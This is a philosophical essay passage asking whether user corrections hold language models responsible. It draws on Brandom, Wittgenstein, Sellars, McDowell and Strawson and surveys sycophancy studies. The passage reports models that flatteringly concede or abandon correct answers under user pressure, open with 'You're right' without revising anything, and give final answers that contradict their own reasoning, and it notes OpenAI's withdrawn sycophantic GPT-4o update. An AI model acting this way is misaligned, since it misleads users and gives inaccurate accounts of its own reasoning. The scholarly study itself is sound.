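Brandom gives this requirement a deeper basis in *A Spirit of Trust*. Following Hegel, he argues that nobody can acquire the standing of a responsible speaker alone, and that others cannot simply impose it. In his sense, recognising someone means granting her the authority to make claims and holding her responsible for them. Anna has this standing only if the people she recognises also recognise her.

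Brandom explains this with chess. A player can choose whose opinion of her game to respect. If she respects only grandmasters, she has set a high standard, and it is up to the grandmasters whether she meets it. Her standing depends on people's attitudes, but no single person controls it. She can't become a good player just by thinking she is one, or by being praised by someone whose judgement she doesn't respect.

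In Hegel's example of recognition going wrong, a master demands obedience from his servant and answers to nobody. He wants the servant to acknowledge his authority, but he has denied the servant the standing that would make this acknowledgement worth having. Brandom reads this as showing that authority without responsibility is defective.

The relation between a rater and a model is similarly one-sided. The rater can mark the model's answer down, but nothing the model outputs can take away her right to give ratings. Her standing is safe because her colleagues and employer recognise her and can tell her when she is wrong. The model gets no standing from being rated. So on Brandom's later account, no number of low ratings can by itself make a model answerable for its claims.

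Arai and Tsugawa point out that models can also evaluate and reinforce each other's outputs in training, without humans present. Perhaps models could then supply the recognition themselves. Usually, however, one model grades and the developer trains another on the grades, and the trained model has no way to challenge the grader. When DeepSeek's model grades its own answers, there is no second party. Wittgenstein compared this sort of check to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it said was true. DeepSeek's small amount of human annotation provides an outside check, but that check comes from people rather than other models.

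A developer could have two models grade each other, so that each changes in response to the other's scores. This still wouldn't be recognition. If two pigeons each controlled the other's grain tray, each would shape the other's behavior, but neither would be granting the other any authority.

Suppose instead that a grader could lose the right to give a grade when another model objects to it. One model marks down the answer "Canberra", and the other objects that the Australian parliament sits there. The grader has no good reply, so it loses its authority to grade claims about capitals until it can justify its grade. This would look much like scorekeeping, but Fenoglio would deny that it was, because he holds that conventions that emerge among interacting models have no standing as norms until people take them up. He calls a system with no people in it "a signal-processing pipeline".

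It is not clear why the assessors have to be human. A better reason to doubt that the two models could hold each other to a norm without people is that they would be using our words. If they agreed after much mutual criticism that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would be wrong, and people could tell them so. To be answerable for claims made in English, they and other English speakers would have to recognise each other's authority, and the models' grading of each other would at most give them standing between themselves.

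But full reciprocity may be too much to ask of a beginner. When a two-year-old calls a cow a dog, her parents correct her, long before she can hold them to any norm. If their corrections already count as holding her to the norm for "dog", this is probably because she is on her way to using the word as they do and, eventually, to correcting them.

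## Can training make a learner a participant in a practice?

A two-year-old can't learn what "dog" means from an explanation, because she doesn't yet know enough words to follow one. Her parents train her by pointing at dogs, repeating the word and correcting her. Within a few years she will be making claims and defending them. So the fact that a language model's abilities come from training cannot by itself show that the model makes no claims, since the same reasoning would show that humans make no claims either. The question is what turns a trained learner into a participant, and whether that could happen to a model.

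### Training before explanation

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" to an assistant, who then brings the right stone. If a tribe had no other words, its children could not learn these from definitions. Adults would have to get them to do the work, use the words while doing it, and react to the words of others. In section 5, Wittgenstein calls this kind of teaching *Abrichtung*, a word German speakers normally use for animals such as dogs and horses. English translations usually render it as "training".

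The training includes pointing at things and naming them, but Wittgenstein adds in section 6 that with different training the same pointing would have produced a different understanding. He compares this to making a brake by connecting a rod and a lever. The lever is a brake lever only as part of the whole mechanism, and on its own it could be anything or nothing. Similarly, a low rating for "Sydney" could teach a model what a capital is only if something like the rest of the mechanism were already there, either from pretraining or in the people around the model.

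In sections 143 to 146, Wittgenstein describes a teacher getting a pupil to write the numbers from 0 to 9. The teacher may begin by guiding the pupil's hand, but the pupil then has to continue alone. The teacher corrects occasional slips. Wittgenstein sees no sharp line between a slip and a misunderstanding, though a pupil who writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 seems to have misunderstood the task. He also doesn't think there is a fixed number of right answers after which the pupil has mastered the system.

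Training relies on reactions the learner already has. In section 185 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and writes 1004 after 1000. He compares the pupil to someone who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. More pointing will not help such a person. But when the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he thought this was how he was meant to do it. He has misunderstood what the teacher wanted, but he still has an idea of a right way to continue, which a cat that turns the wrong button to get out of a box presumably lacks.

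In section 198, Wittgenstein considers the worry that training supplies only a cause. If a traveller turns left at a signpost because her training makes her react that way, the training explains why she turned, but not why her turning counts as following the sign. He answers that people can follow signposts only where there is a custom of using them. That custom makes the traveller's trained reaction a case of following the sign. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) connects this answer with his rejection of purely private standards, which would leave no difference between seeming right and being right.

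Wittgenstein therefore identifies no inner event that ends the training. The pupil continues alone, often enough and much as others would, within an existing custom. A model also continues very well alone, and it learned from text by people who share the custom. It is less certain that the same ways of continuing come naturally to it as to them. For example, a model that tended to name a less famous city when asked for a country's capital would look right until somebody asked about France, whose capital is its most famous city. This possibility is a reason to test models on unusual cases, but it doesn't show that they are outside the custom, since children also pick up odd rules that go unnoticed for a while.

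### Could reward supply a custom?

If trained reactions need a custom to count as following a rule, it matters where customs can come from. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, claim that reward can supply one. They trained pairs of small programs, called agents, that started without any language. At the start of each ten-step round, each agent saw which of three states it was in. To earn reward, it had to choose actions that depended on its partner's state as well as its own, and it could learn about its partner only through a channel with seven possible signals. The signals meant nothing at first, but the agents settled on a code. After training, they got the action that depended on the partner's state right 91% of the time. In two variants of the experiment, they did no better than guessing when the channel was cut.

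Wu and Xiao read Wittgenstein as saying that a sign has meaning where a practice distinguishes correct uses from incorrect ones, and they write, "Task reward supplies this practice." A signal carries information about a state that only the sender can see, but the receiver's success or failure is a check that doesn't depend on how things seem to the sender. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) makes the same claim about another pair of agents, with the partners taking the place of the community and the penalty for a misunderstanding serving as the public criterion.

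Reward provides an outside check on the agents' signals, but this falls short of a standard of correctness. Suppose a bug in the program rewarded the agents for wrong actions. They would settle on a signaling code that suited the bug, and only the experimenters could say that something had gone wrong. Between the two agents, a bad signal leads to less reward and becomes rarer, as in operant conditioning.

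The agents do react to some of their own failures. In the main version, the channel sometimes garbles a signal, and the sender receives an echo of what went out. After a garbled echo, senders became more likely to signal again, which on average helped their partners. In a version where the echo came from a different round, the agents learned to ignore it. Signalling again after a garbled echo looks rather like a speaker realising that she has misspoken. But when the experimenters forced a wrong signal and the sender signalled again, it repeated the wrong signal 39% of the time and sent the one it had originally chosen only 5% of the time. Repetition may have had its own use in the code, so this isn't necessarily a failed correction, but it isn't much like Anna saying "Sorry, I meant Canberra".

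The agents also had trouble extending what they had learned to new cases. The right action depended on a further number, the context, and Wu and Xiao tested three contexts that were not in training. The signals still carried the sender's state, and the receiver's internal activity still registered it, but the receiver's actions were no better than chance. This failure should count less against the agents because each new context used an input that had never been active before, so they could not tell which number it stood for. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, by contrast, knows what 1000 is. Wu and Xiao say that whether their agents follow a rule or merely accord with one depends on one's philosophical commitments.

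Even if reward did give these agents a practice, it would be a practice of their own. Wu and Xiao avoid using language models as agents because such models inherit so much from human text. But that inheritance matters for "Sydney", which is a mistake within a practice that already exists. Feedback only has to bring the model into that practice.

### The trainer's rule and the trainee's

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, on whom Brandom draws heavily, explained how a learner can come under rules that she doesn't yet understand. In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), he distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. His example of an ought-to-be is that a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. A clock can conform to this rule without being able to obey it, and the rule implies that the clockmaker ought to make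 the chimes strike on time. As O'Shea (2018) explains in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, Sellars called an ought-to-be a "rule of criticism" and an ought-to-do a "rule of action".

It ought to be the case that English speakers are disposed to call red apples red. A child can conform to this norm without understanding it, because her parents understand it and train her to conform. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) describes trainers as reasoning that trainees ought to behave in a certain way, and that they themselves ought therefore to do whatever is likely to bring this about. They reinforce behaviour that fits the pattern and let other behaviour die out. Sellars compares this to the way natural selection produced the "language" of bees, but the child's trainers have the pattern in mind.

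Preference training fits this description closely. A developer who thinks the model ought to answer "Canberra" concludes that they ought to collect ratings and adjust the model's weights. The norm helps explain the model's behaviour even if the model doesn't understand it. But a butcher who adjusts his scales fits the description too, so the difference between a speaker and a pair of scales must lie in what the trainee becomes through training.

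A child begins with noises that adults classify as words only "by courtesy and anticipation". In Sellars's view, she says something once her noises function as words do when she responds to things, draws inferences and acts. She becomes a full member of the linguistic community later, when she can train and criticise others and even herself, and can formulate new standards. In training others, she follows the rules about learners that her own trainers followed with her.

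Parts of this account favour the model. Sellars thinks that adult speakers infer by trained patterns throughout life rather than by consulting rules, so it is no objection to a model that it does so too. He also thinks that a learner gropes at all levels of language together, rather than mastering talk about things before starting on talk about words. Pretraining similarly mixes these levels, since the same forum thread may contain both "Sydney is the capital" and "No, it's Canberra".

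Models also correct users, mark essays and grade other models' answers for training, but producing corrections isn't enough to make them trainers in Sellars's sense. His trainer acts because the trainee ought to behave in a certain way, whereas a grading model may only be conforming to another ought-to-be, that its grades should match the rubric. One way to tell the difference is to see what happens when the teaching fails. A parent whose child keeps calling cows dogs will try something else, perhaps a trip to a farm. A grader that gives the same low score a thousand times while the answers get no better is not trying to teach anything. A model that runs a whole training project, and changes its method when the trainee doesn't improve, is much more like the parent. Someone could object that its changes of method are only trained patterns, but the same objection could be made about parents.

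### Upbringing and second nature

Brandom's colleague John McDowell describes a deeper change in the learner. In *Mind and World* (1994), he asks how natural creatures can respond to reasons when reasons play no part in the laws of nature. He draws his answer from Aristotle's ethics, in which a good upbringing gives a child habits of thought and action. Through these habits she comes to recognize reasons, such as a friend's need for help, and responding to them becomes second nature. McDowell extends this account to thought in general. He argues that human beings start life as mere animals and become thinkers as they grow up, largely by acquiring a language, which stores what earlier generations have worked out about what is a reason for what.

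On this view, mere training ends when the learner responds to reasons as reasons. A dog and a person may both run to the door when they hear keys, but the person can also ask whether the sound shows that somebody is going out. McDowell thinks each generation inherits this kind of reflection, along with an obligation to keep practicing it.

If language is a store of reasons, a model has had access to far more of it than any child. When the model outputs that parliament sits in Canberra, it draws on that store, and a user can then ask whether the location of parliament is a good reason. Anyone who denies that the model's reply is reflection has to say what is missing, not just that the reply results from training.

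Language models may have only a record of other people's upbringings and lack one of their own. In McDowell's account, a child learns what people count as reasons and comes to care about those reasons together. Her upbringing shapes what she notices and wants as well as what she can say. The models that argued that a shiv is "just a small weapon" had learned to cite their rules, but after further training the rules no longer restrained them. This isn't decisive, because people with excellent upbringings make excuses too. But a person's excuse usually shows that the rule still matters to her to some extent, and it is unclear whether the models' excuses showed the same.

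McDowell also says that second nature has to develop from what a normal human organism is capable of. A child learns "hot", "hungry" and "mine" while she burns her fingers, waits for dinner and fights over toys. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) makes a related condition explicit. It distinguishes producing sentences and using them in a task from linguistic agency, in which speaking helps regulate the speaker's own life and has consequences that affect how she acts later. A model can clearly do the first two. The condition does not rule out machines in principle, since the paper applies it to an artificial individual with a continuing embodied life. For Fenoglio, neither a body nor greater ability would give a model a position in the practice.

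How much the lack of bodily needs matters probably depends on the claim. Someone who has never been hungry may not fully understand "hungry". But a child learns what a capital is from what people tell her, much as a model learns it from what people have written. For claims of fact, the lack of a shared life seems more serious. Anna will see Ben and Carla again, and if she is often wrong, they will stop taking her word for things. A model usually has no such history with its user.

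### Borrowed standing

The Wittgenstein scholar Meredith Williams concentrates on learners who cannot yet respond to reasons. Suppose a one-year-old says "ball" and her father hands her the ball. She does not yet know the difference between asking for a ball and naming one. In *Blind Obedience* (2010), Williams argues that a novice's performances count as moves in a practice because competent speakers supply the background the novice lacks. Here the father supplies the setting, takes the sound as a request and knows what would satisfy it, so the child's standing in the practice depends on him.

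For Williams, the novice stops being a novice when she no longer depends on this support. What counts as doing the same thing again is then as obvious to her as to everyone else. The book's title alludes to Wittgenstein's remark that he obeys the rule blindly, by which he means only that he does not choose between interpretations at every step.

Users also supply a lot of background to models. They decide what the question is, take the output as an answer and act on it. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* argues that conversations with users provide a model's social grounding, so it is a mistake to look for it in the model's inner layers. Both sides can be expected to make errors, and the dialogue needs ways to resolve them. On this view, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could count as a claim because a user asked a question and could take the sentence as an answer.

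But the father lends his daughter standing partly because he expects her to take over, which is presumably why Sellars wrote of anticipation as well as courtesy. P. F. Strawson makes a similar point about how parents' attitudes change as children grow up. A deployed model will not develop, because its weights are fixed. Yet expectation can't be the whole explanation, because people also treat the sounds of relatives with severe intellectual disabilities as requests, whether or not they expect those relatives ever to speak. They share a life with these relatives in a way that a user does not with a model.

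The comparison with a novice also misdescribes the model's abilities. A one-year-old needs to borrow standing because she lacks competence, but a model can often explain the difference between a capital and a largest city better than the user can. If the model has no standing of its own, the reason is not that it lacks this kind of competence, so a user can't solve the problem by supplying more.

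### Conforming and taking part

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, looks for a criterion that is easier to observe. He distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A program that labels pictures of tigers "There is a tiger" conforms to a norm. A speaker participates if she can treat the norm as a reason, which others can ask for and dispute. They might say the norm doesn't apply because the animal is only a large tabby cat, or question the norm itself ("Says who?").

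Much of this happens in what linguists call repair, in which speakers fix mistakes and misunderstandings. Schlangen cites one study in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to repair, and another that found an attempt at repair about every 1.4 minutes in conversations across languages. In his interpretation, adults recognise the child's attempt as the use of a norm, then show her how to follow it properly. If so, she is already participating in the practice while she is being trained. Adults also sometimes have to settle what the norms are, as when the US Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanically they are fruit.

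According to Schlangen, the objection that a sufficiently accurate program would never need repair, and so would participate simply by conforming, assumes that the data contain one correct set of norms. That may be nearly true for capitals, but it is not true for "weed", since gardeners can disagree about whether a plant is one without either being wrong about the plant.

In 2022, Schlangen held that language systems could only conform. In his example, a user held up two objects and asked a GPT-3 model which was green, and the model repeated its description of the colour. He thought a system would come closer to meaningful language if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and reacted to corrections. Current models offer explanations and react to corrections, and many can process pictures. They can also dispute a norm, for instance by objecting to a user who insists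 that a capital is by definition the largest city. If participation consists in making such moves, models have come much closer to it since 2022, although a model that makes the right moves in one conversation may not make them consistently.

Schlangen's other requirement is harder to meet. He says that a system cannot take on the commitments that its sentences suggest, because it cannot "suffer the consequences", and that the organisation deploying it must take them on instead. Young children are also largely protected from consequences. Nobody stops trusting a two-year-old because she called a cow a dog. As she gets older, people start to rely on her word, and they stop if she is careless. This part of becoming a speaker depends on how others treat her as well as on what she has learned, so more training alone could not provide it for a model. Users would also have to be able to withdraw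 their trust in a way that changed what the model could later claim.

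## What does a user's correction do within a conversation?

A user who types "It's Canberra" after a model outputs "Sydney" can usually change what the model outputs for the rest of that conversation, but not afterwards. Carla's challenge at dinner could have a longer effect, because Anna might still remember it a year later. One argument is that this difference shows the model never really revised anything. Whether that follows depends partly on how a typed correction works and partly on what a model responds to when it changes its answer.

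### The same weights with more text

A user's correction becomes part of the text from which the model calculates its next words, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If the model says Australia's capital is Sydney and the user replies "It's Canberra," the model will very likely apologize and say "Canberra." If she then asks how far the capital is from the sea, the model will probably answer for Canberra, because her correction is still in the text. A new conversation doesn't include the correction, so "Sydney" is as likely as it was the first time.

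In-context learning is a model's ability to learn from the text it is given. Arai and Tsugawa mistakenly describe it as "parameter shifts" (changes to the model's weights) during interaction. They cite Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), who state in *A Survey on In-context Learning* that it involves no parameter updates.

A mathematical result does come close to what Arai and Tsugawa say. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the blocks of computation from which language models are built. They prove that adding a piece of text has the same effect on a block's output as leaving the text out and changing some of the weights:

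T(W; C, x) = T(W + ΔW; C without Y, x)

Here T is the block's output, W is the set of weights in one of its layers, C is the conversation so far, Y is a part of it such as the user's correction, and x is the token the block is processing. ΔW is the change to W that would make up for removing Y from C.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and a user's correction raises that input from 3 to 4.5, so the output is 9. Without the correction, the layer would have needed a weight of 3 to output 9, so the correction has the same effect as changing the weight from 2 to 3. But the weight stays at 2 throughout, so nothing has to be changed back when the conversation ends. Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never carries out the equivalent update. That update would also differ from token to token, so the correction doesn't correspond to any single new set of weights.

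The mistake matters because it makes a typed correction look like a small amount of preference training, which changes the answers everybody gets. A typed correction reaches other conversations only if a memory feature saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the text of later ones. A note that the capital is Canberra might then prevent the error for months, but it would still be text in the conversation, and it would normally affect only the user whose conversations the feature stores.

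### An error that returns after a reset

In *Do LLMs Speak?* (2026), the philosopher Tanner Leighton gives an example almost identical to the Sydney case. A user writes that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model replies that the user is absolutely right and apologises. Leighton accepts that the model takes part in linguistic practice to some extent, since people can draw inferences from its outputs, challenge them and get them adjusted. He calls this norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track norms and adjust to them through learned patterns of behaviour. He considers it different in kind from norm-responsibility, the capacity to recognise oneself as bound by a norm, to own one's commitments and to answer for breaking them. He holds that current models have norm-sensitivity but entirely lack norm-responsibility.

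After a user corrects a model, it may make the same mistake when asked the same question in a new conversation. Leighton takes this as evidence that no genuine revision occurred. He argues similarly that a model may reason its way to one side of a dilemma, then to the other side after a reset, without any pressure to reconcile the two.

He is right that errors come back. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had got wrong twice in a row. When asked again in a fresh chat, the model got all of them wrong again. Nobody had corrected it beforehand, but a correction in an earlier chat would not have affected the fresh one.

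An error that returns doesn't clearly show that there was no revision. Suppose Anna has severe amnesia and forgets each evening by the next morning. One evening she says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that she plans to tour parliament on a trip there. Carla says, "It's Canberra." Anna replies, "Of course, that's where parliament is," and drops the plan. The next evening she says again that Sydney is the capital, but she did revise her claim the first time. If she had gone back to planning the tour ten minutes later, Carla could have objected that she had just agreed parliament was in Canberra. Her amnesia limits how long a revision lasts, but her friends can still hold her to what she said for the rest of the evening.

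Scorekeeping can work the same way over a single conversation. A user can strike "Sydney is the capital" from the model's list of claims, along with whatever followed from it, add "Canberra is the capital", and object if a later output conflicts with the new claim. Her score for the model is useful for as long as the chat lasts.

Leighton could reply that Anna, unlike the model, recognises the claim as her own during the evening. That may be true, but the reset is not evidence for it, because Anna's error also comes back. Leighton would need to find the difference within the conversation.

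He could make a better objection, that people's scores normally outlast a conversation. If Anna had no amnesia, Ben could hold her to what she said last week, and even with amnesia her friends could remind her of it. A user could paste yesterday's transcript into a new chat and ask the model to explain itself, but whether she would be asking the same speaker depends on what, if anything, the speaker is.

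Memory features do not change Leighton's verdict, because he thinks retrieving a statement is different from owning it. To own its earlier statements, a system would have to treat them as commitments that it must defend, revise or retract, and current systems treat them as more text that makes some outputs more likely. But the same question arises if Anna writes the correction in a notebook. If she read the entry and said "Sydney" anyway, without comment, the notebook would not have helped her keep a commitment. It would have helped if she stuck to the entry or explained why she now disagreed with it. We can test whether a model with a memory feature does either. Leighton says both that the gap is conceptual, not an engineering deficiency, and that his analysis covers only current systems. These claims are compatible if the distinction is conceptual but which side a given system falls on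 is a factual question.

### Telling reasons from pressure

What a model responds to before the reset is better evidence than the reset. A model that withdraws "Sydney" because parliament sits in Canberra resembles Anna much more than one that withdraws any answer a user seems to dislike. Both would give the same apology, so we can't tell them apart from a single exchange.

Some tests of sycophancy can't distinguish giving in to pressure from correcting a mistake. In SycEval, a test from 2025, a challenger rebuts a model's answer to a mathematical or medical question. The mildest rebuttal is a plain contradiction, and stronger ones add a claim to expertise, then a justification, then a fabricated citation. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, objects that SycEval counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, so a model that corrects a mistake after a valid challenge gets a worse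 result. SycEval reports changes from wrong to right separately, but it also includes them in the overall rate.

The fabricated citation is a further problem because a model that gives way to it may be responding to what looks like a good reason. Similarly, if Carla had invented a government website, Anna would have been misled rather than spineless.

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varies evidence and pressure independently. Each scenario starts from a claim such as "The patient should receive antibiotics." Different versions add a relevant fact, a demand from somebody with a stake in the decision, both, or neither. The fact and the demand favour the same conclusion. The following table applies this design to a model that has output "Sydney".

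| | The user doesn't insist | The user insists that it's Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| **No relevant reason** | Neither kind of model changes its answer | Only a model that responds to pressure changes its answer |
| **A good reason, such as where parliament sits** | Only a model that responds to reasons changes its answer | Both kinds of model change their answer |

Everyday corrections often belong in the bottom right cell, where the two kinds of model behave alike. We can distinguish the models by their behavior in the bottom left and top right cells. If a real model responds to both reasons and pressure, the useful measure is how much each changes its answers.

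Guo and Cui applied the design to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 36 scenarios. Broad differences between models could change with the form of the control messages, the sampling settings or the required answer format, so a single test is a poor basis for classifying a model. They also found that some instructions made models follow pressure less by making them move the opposite way, which is still a response to pressure, as when a model switches to Sydney because a user insists on Canberra.

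### "Are you sure?"

The simplest challenge gives no reason and names no alternative. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer. Lee varied the maximum length of the reply.

The length made a large difference. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers on a test of general knowledge and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

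change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the share of first answers that were right, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected, and k is the share of right answers that it abandoned. Qwen3-4B got 66% right at first, so the longer replies raised its accuracy by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 percentage points. The shorter replies lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

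Guessing does not easily explain the corrections. Each question had four options, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with another at random would have been right a third of the time, less than 43.2%. The model's second choice might be better than random, but the effect of longer replies suggests that it was also working something out. If so, "Are you sure?" made the model look for a justification, as a challenge is supposed to do in Brandom's scheme.

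With short replies, the model's behaviour looked more like a general tendency to change its answer. Lee trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. The classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, but only when replies were short. Lee found the same difference in the two other models tested this way.

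A model's apology doesn't reliably show that it has revised anything. OLMo 2 7B, another of the four models, opened about 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. A user who read only the first sentence would update her score for the model wrongly.

On Brandom's account, a speaker who cannot meet a challenge may lose her right to the claim, but she doesn't gain a right to a different one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model making this mistake. The model correctly answers that Brendan Canty is a musician, but when the user asks only whether it is sure, it says he is a poet, though nobody had suggested that. Similarly, if Anna could not defend "Canberra", she should have said that she wasn't sure.

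Larger reasoning models also sometimes change their answers when challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% after a user's false counter-claim, depending on the model. OpenAI's o3 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 18% of trials. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that the smaller o3-mini almost never changed its answer when the challenge came with no supporting argument. But it counted all changes, including corrections of wrong answers, so a low rate can also mean that the model kept its errors.

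### When the user supplies an answer or a reason

The user in the Sydney case supplies an answer, Canberra, rather than only asking whether the model is sure. Tran separated the answers users supply from the other things they do, such as asking again or saying that the model's answer is wrong. On open questions with short answers, supplying the correct answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model. When the user supplied a plausible wrong answer, the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made the model's answers less stable but almost never corrected them.

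This last result may differ from Lee's 43.2% because Tran's models had to answer briefly and had no list of options to choose from. Lee's results with short replies are closer to Tran's.

A user who gave the correct answer repaired 75% to 95% of the 81 persistent errors that a fresh chat had failed to repair, depending on the phrasing. Tran also gave several models a sentence retrieved from a collection of texts. Sentences containing the correct answer repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors. Sentences without it repaired at most 16% and could turn up to 70% of a model's right answers wrong.

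Accepting a user's answer isn't always a failure, even though these results may suggest that the models copy whatever answer they see. People also take each other's word for things, as Ben did with Anna, and a user who says "It's Canberra" gives some reason to believe it just by saying so. But a model that accepts "Perth" as readily as "Canberra" is failing, especially if it could have given good grounds for "Canberra" had the user asked.

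Ma and colleagues compared a supplied answer with a supplied reason. They first collected questions that four small open models had answered correctly, and replied, "I think the answer is [a wrong answer]. Are you sure?" For questions that the models had got wrong, they supplied a reference note, such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution to a maths problem. In a third condition, the user put forward the content of the note as her own opinion. Averaged over four sets of questions, the results were:

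| Model | Abandoned a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 comes closest to the pattern expected of a model that responds to reasons. On the maths problems it gave way to pressure only 3.9% of the time but corrected 67.3% of its errors after seeing a worked solution. Llama 3.2 gave way 91.4% of the time on the same set and corrected 90.4% of its errors, so it went along with nearly everything. The comparison isn't perfect, because the rates of giving way cover questions a model had answered correctly, while the correction rates cover questions it had got wrong, which were probably harder.

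The last column shows that all four models corrected themselves less often when the note was presented as the user's opinion than when it was attributed to a reference work, as a sensible person would. This is some evidence against the view that these models only try to please, because a model that did so should have corrected itself more often when the note was the user's opinion.

When Ma and colleagues trained the models to resist pressure, some became less likely to correct their errors. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its errors 53.7 points less often after a reference note. It seems to have learned to keep its answers more than to check them against evidence. Training it on examples of both resisting pressure and correcting errors improved both behaviours on three of the four sets of questions, so resisting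 pressure doesn't have to make a model worse at correcting errors.

All the models in the table are small, and the most capable models of 2026 may do better. A larger model's written reasoning could also show what it responded to, but only if its answer follows from that reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under pressure for eight turns. Among the models that reasoned well, the most common failure was that the final answer switched to a wrong option while the written reasoning still correctly supported the right one.

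This conflict between reasoning and answer is better evidence for Leighton than the reset, because it occurs within one conversation and a lack of memory can't explain it. If Anna said that parliament sits in Canberra, that this makes Canberra the capital, and that the answer is therefore Sydney, her friends would wonder whether she meant any of it. But if a user could see the reasoning and pointed out the conflict, a model that then restored its original answer would be doing some of the reconciling that Leighton finds missing.

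### How a click can reach later training

The effect of a typed correction normally ends with the conversation, but a thumbs-down rating can affect the weights of a later model. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025 shows how training on user ratings can go wrong.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI said users' clicks are often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that training on them, together with the other changes in the update, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Paid raters also show some preference for agreement, but they have instructions to follow. OpenAI did not establish how much of the problem came from the clicks alone.

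A click also lacks most of what makes a typed correction a challenge. If a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney, a user who types "It's Canberra" identifies both the claim she disputes and her replacement for it. Her thumbs-down could mean that the answer was false, too long or rude. Another user, sure that the capital is Sydney, may click thumbs-down because the model correctly kept "Canberra" as its answer. If the developer trains on both clicks without checking who was right, the first makes "Sydney" less likely in a later version and the second makes it more likely.

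The second user's click may do wider damage, because it penalises the model for standing by a right answer. Enough clicks like his could make a later model more likely to give in to anyone who corrects it. A user who then corrected that model successfully would have less reason to think it changed its answer because she was right.

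## Is correcting a model a way of holding it responsible or of managing it?

A user who types "It's Canberra" may be arguing with the model, or she may only be trying to get a better answer from it. The words are the same either way, so the difference must be in her attitude. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson described the two attitudes in a 1962 lecture on free will.

### Two ways of dealing with a person

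If a man steps on Anna's hand by accident while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will resent him much less. Strawson uses a similar example in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) to show how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. He calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, and says they rest on a demand that others show us some goodwill. We take the participant attitude towards someone when we treat her as a person who can be the object of such feelings.

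Strawson distinguishes two kinds of plea that can soften resentment. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" change how we see the injury, but we still treat the person as a responsible agent. A plea such as "He's only a child" changes how we see the person himself. It gives us reason to take the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson therefore counts training as a form of objective treatment.

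The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson adds that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can fight or negotiate with him but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

Strawson argues that we stop resenting a deluded man because his delusions make ordinary dealings with him impossible, and never because his behaviour had causes, since everyone's behaviour may have causes. He would therefore not accept that models deserve only the objective attitude, in which we manage them rather than argue with them, because their outputs are calculated. Someone who thinks models should be treated this way has to say what they are incapable of.

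### An engineer, a rater and a user

Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to train the next version of a model to stick to its answers more firmly under pressure. She considers the likely effects on users and which data to use. If the "Sydney" persona keeps reappearing, she changes the data. Her attitude to the model is objective, in that she may feel let down by the colleague who chose the data but not by the model.

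Emil, the rater who knows the capital, marks the Sydney answer as inaccurate and moves on. He has no reason to resent the answer, because it hasn't misled him. He might feel what Strawson calls indignation, a reaction on behalf of others, about an answer that could poison somebody. But he can mark "Sydney" down without any attitude to whatever produced it. An examiner marking an anonymous script still takes it to be somebody's attempt and expects that the candidate may appeal, whereas Emil need not think of the answer as anyone's attempt. He may be applying a norm to a sentence without taking either attitude to the model.

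A user who writes, "You told me the opposite a minute ago," may be holding the model responsible or managing it. She addresses the model directly and complains that it contradicted itself, which looks like the participant attitude. But she may write this only because she has found that it tends to produce a more careful answer.

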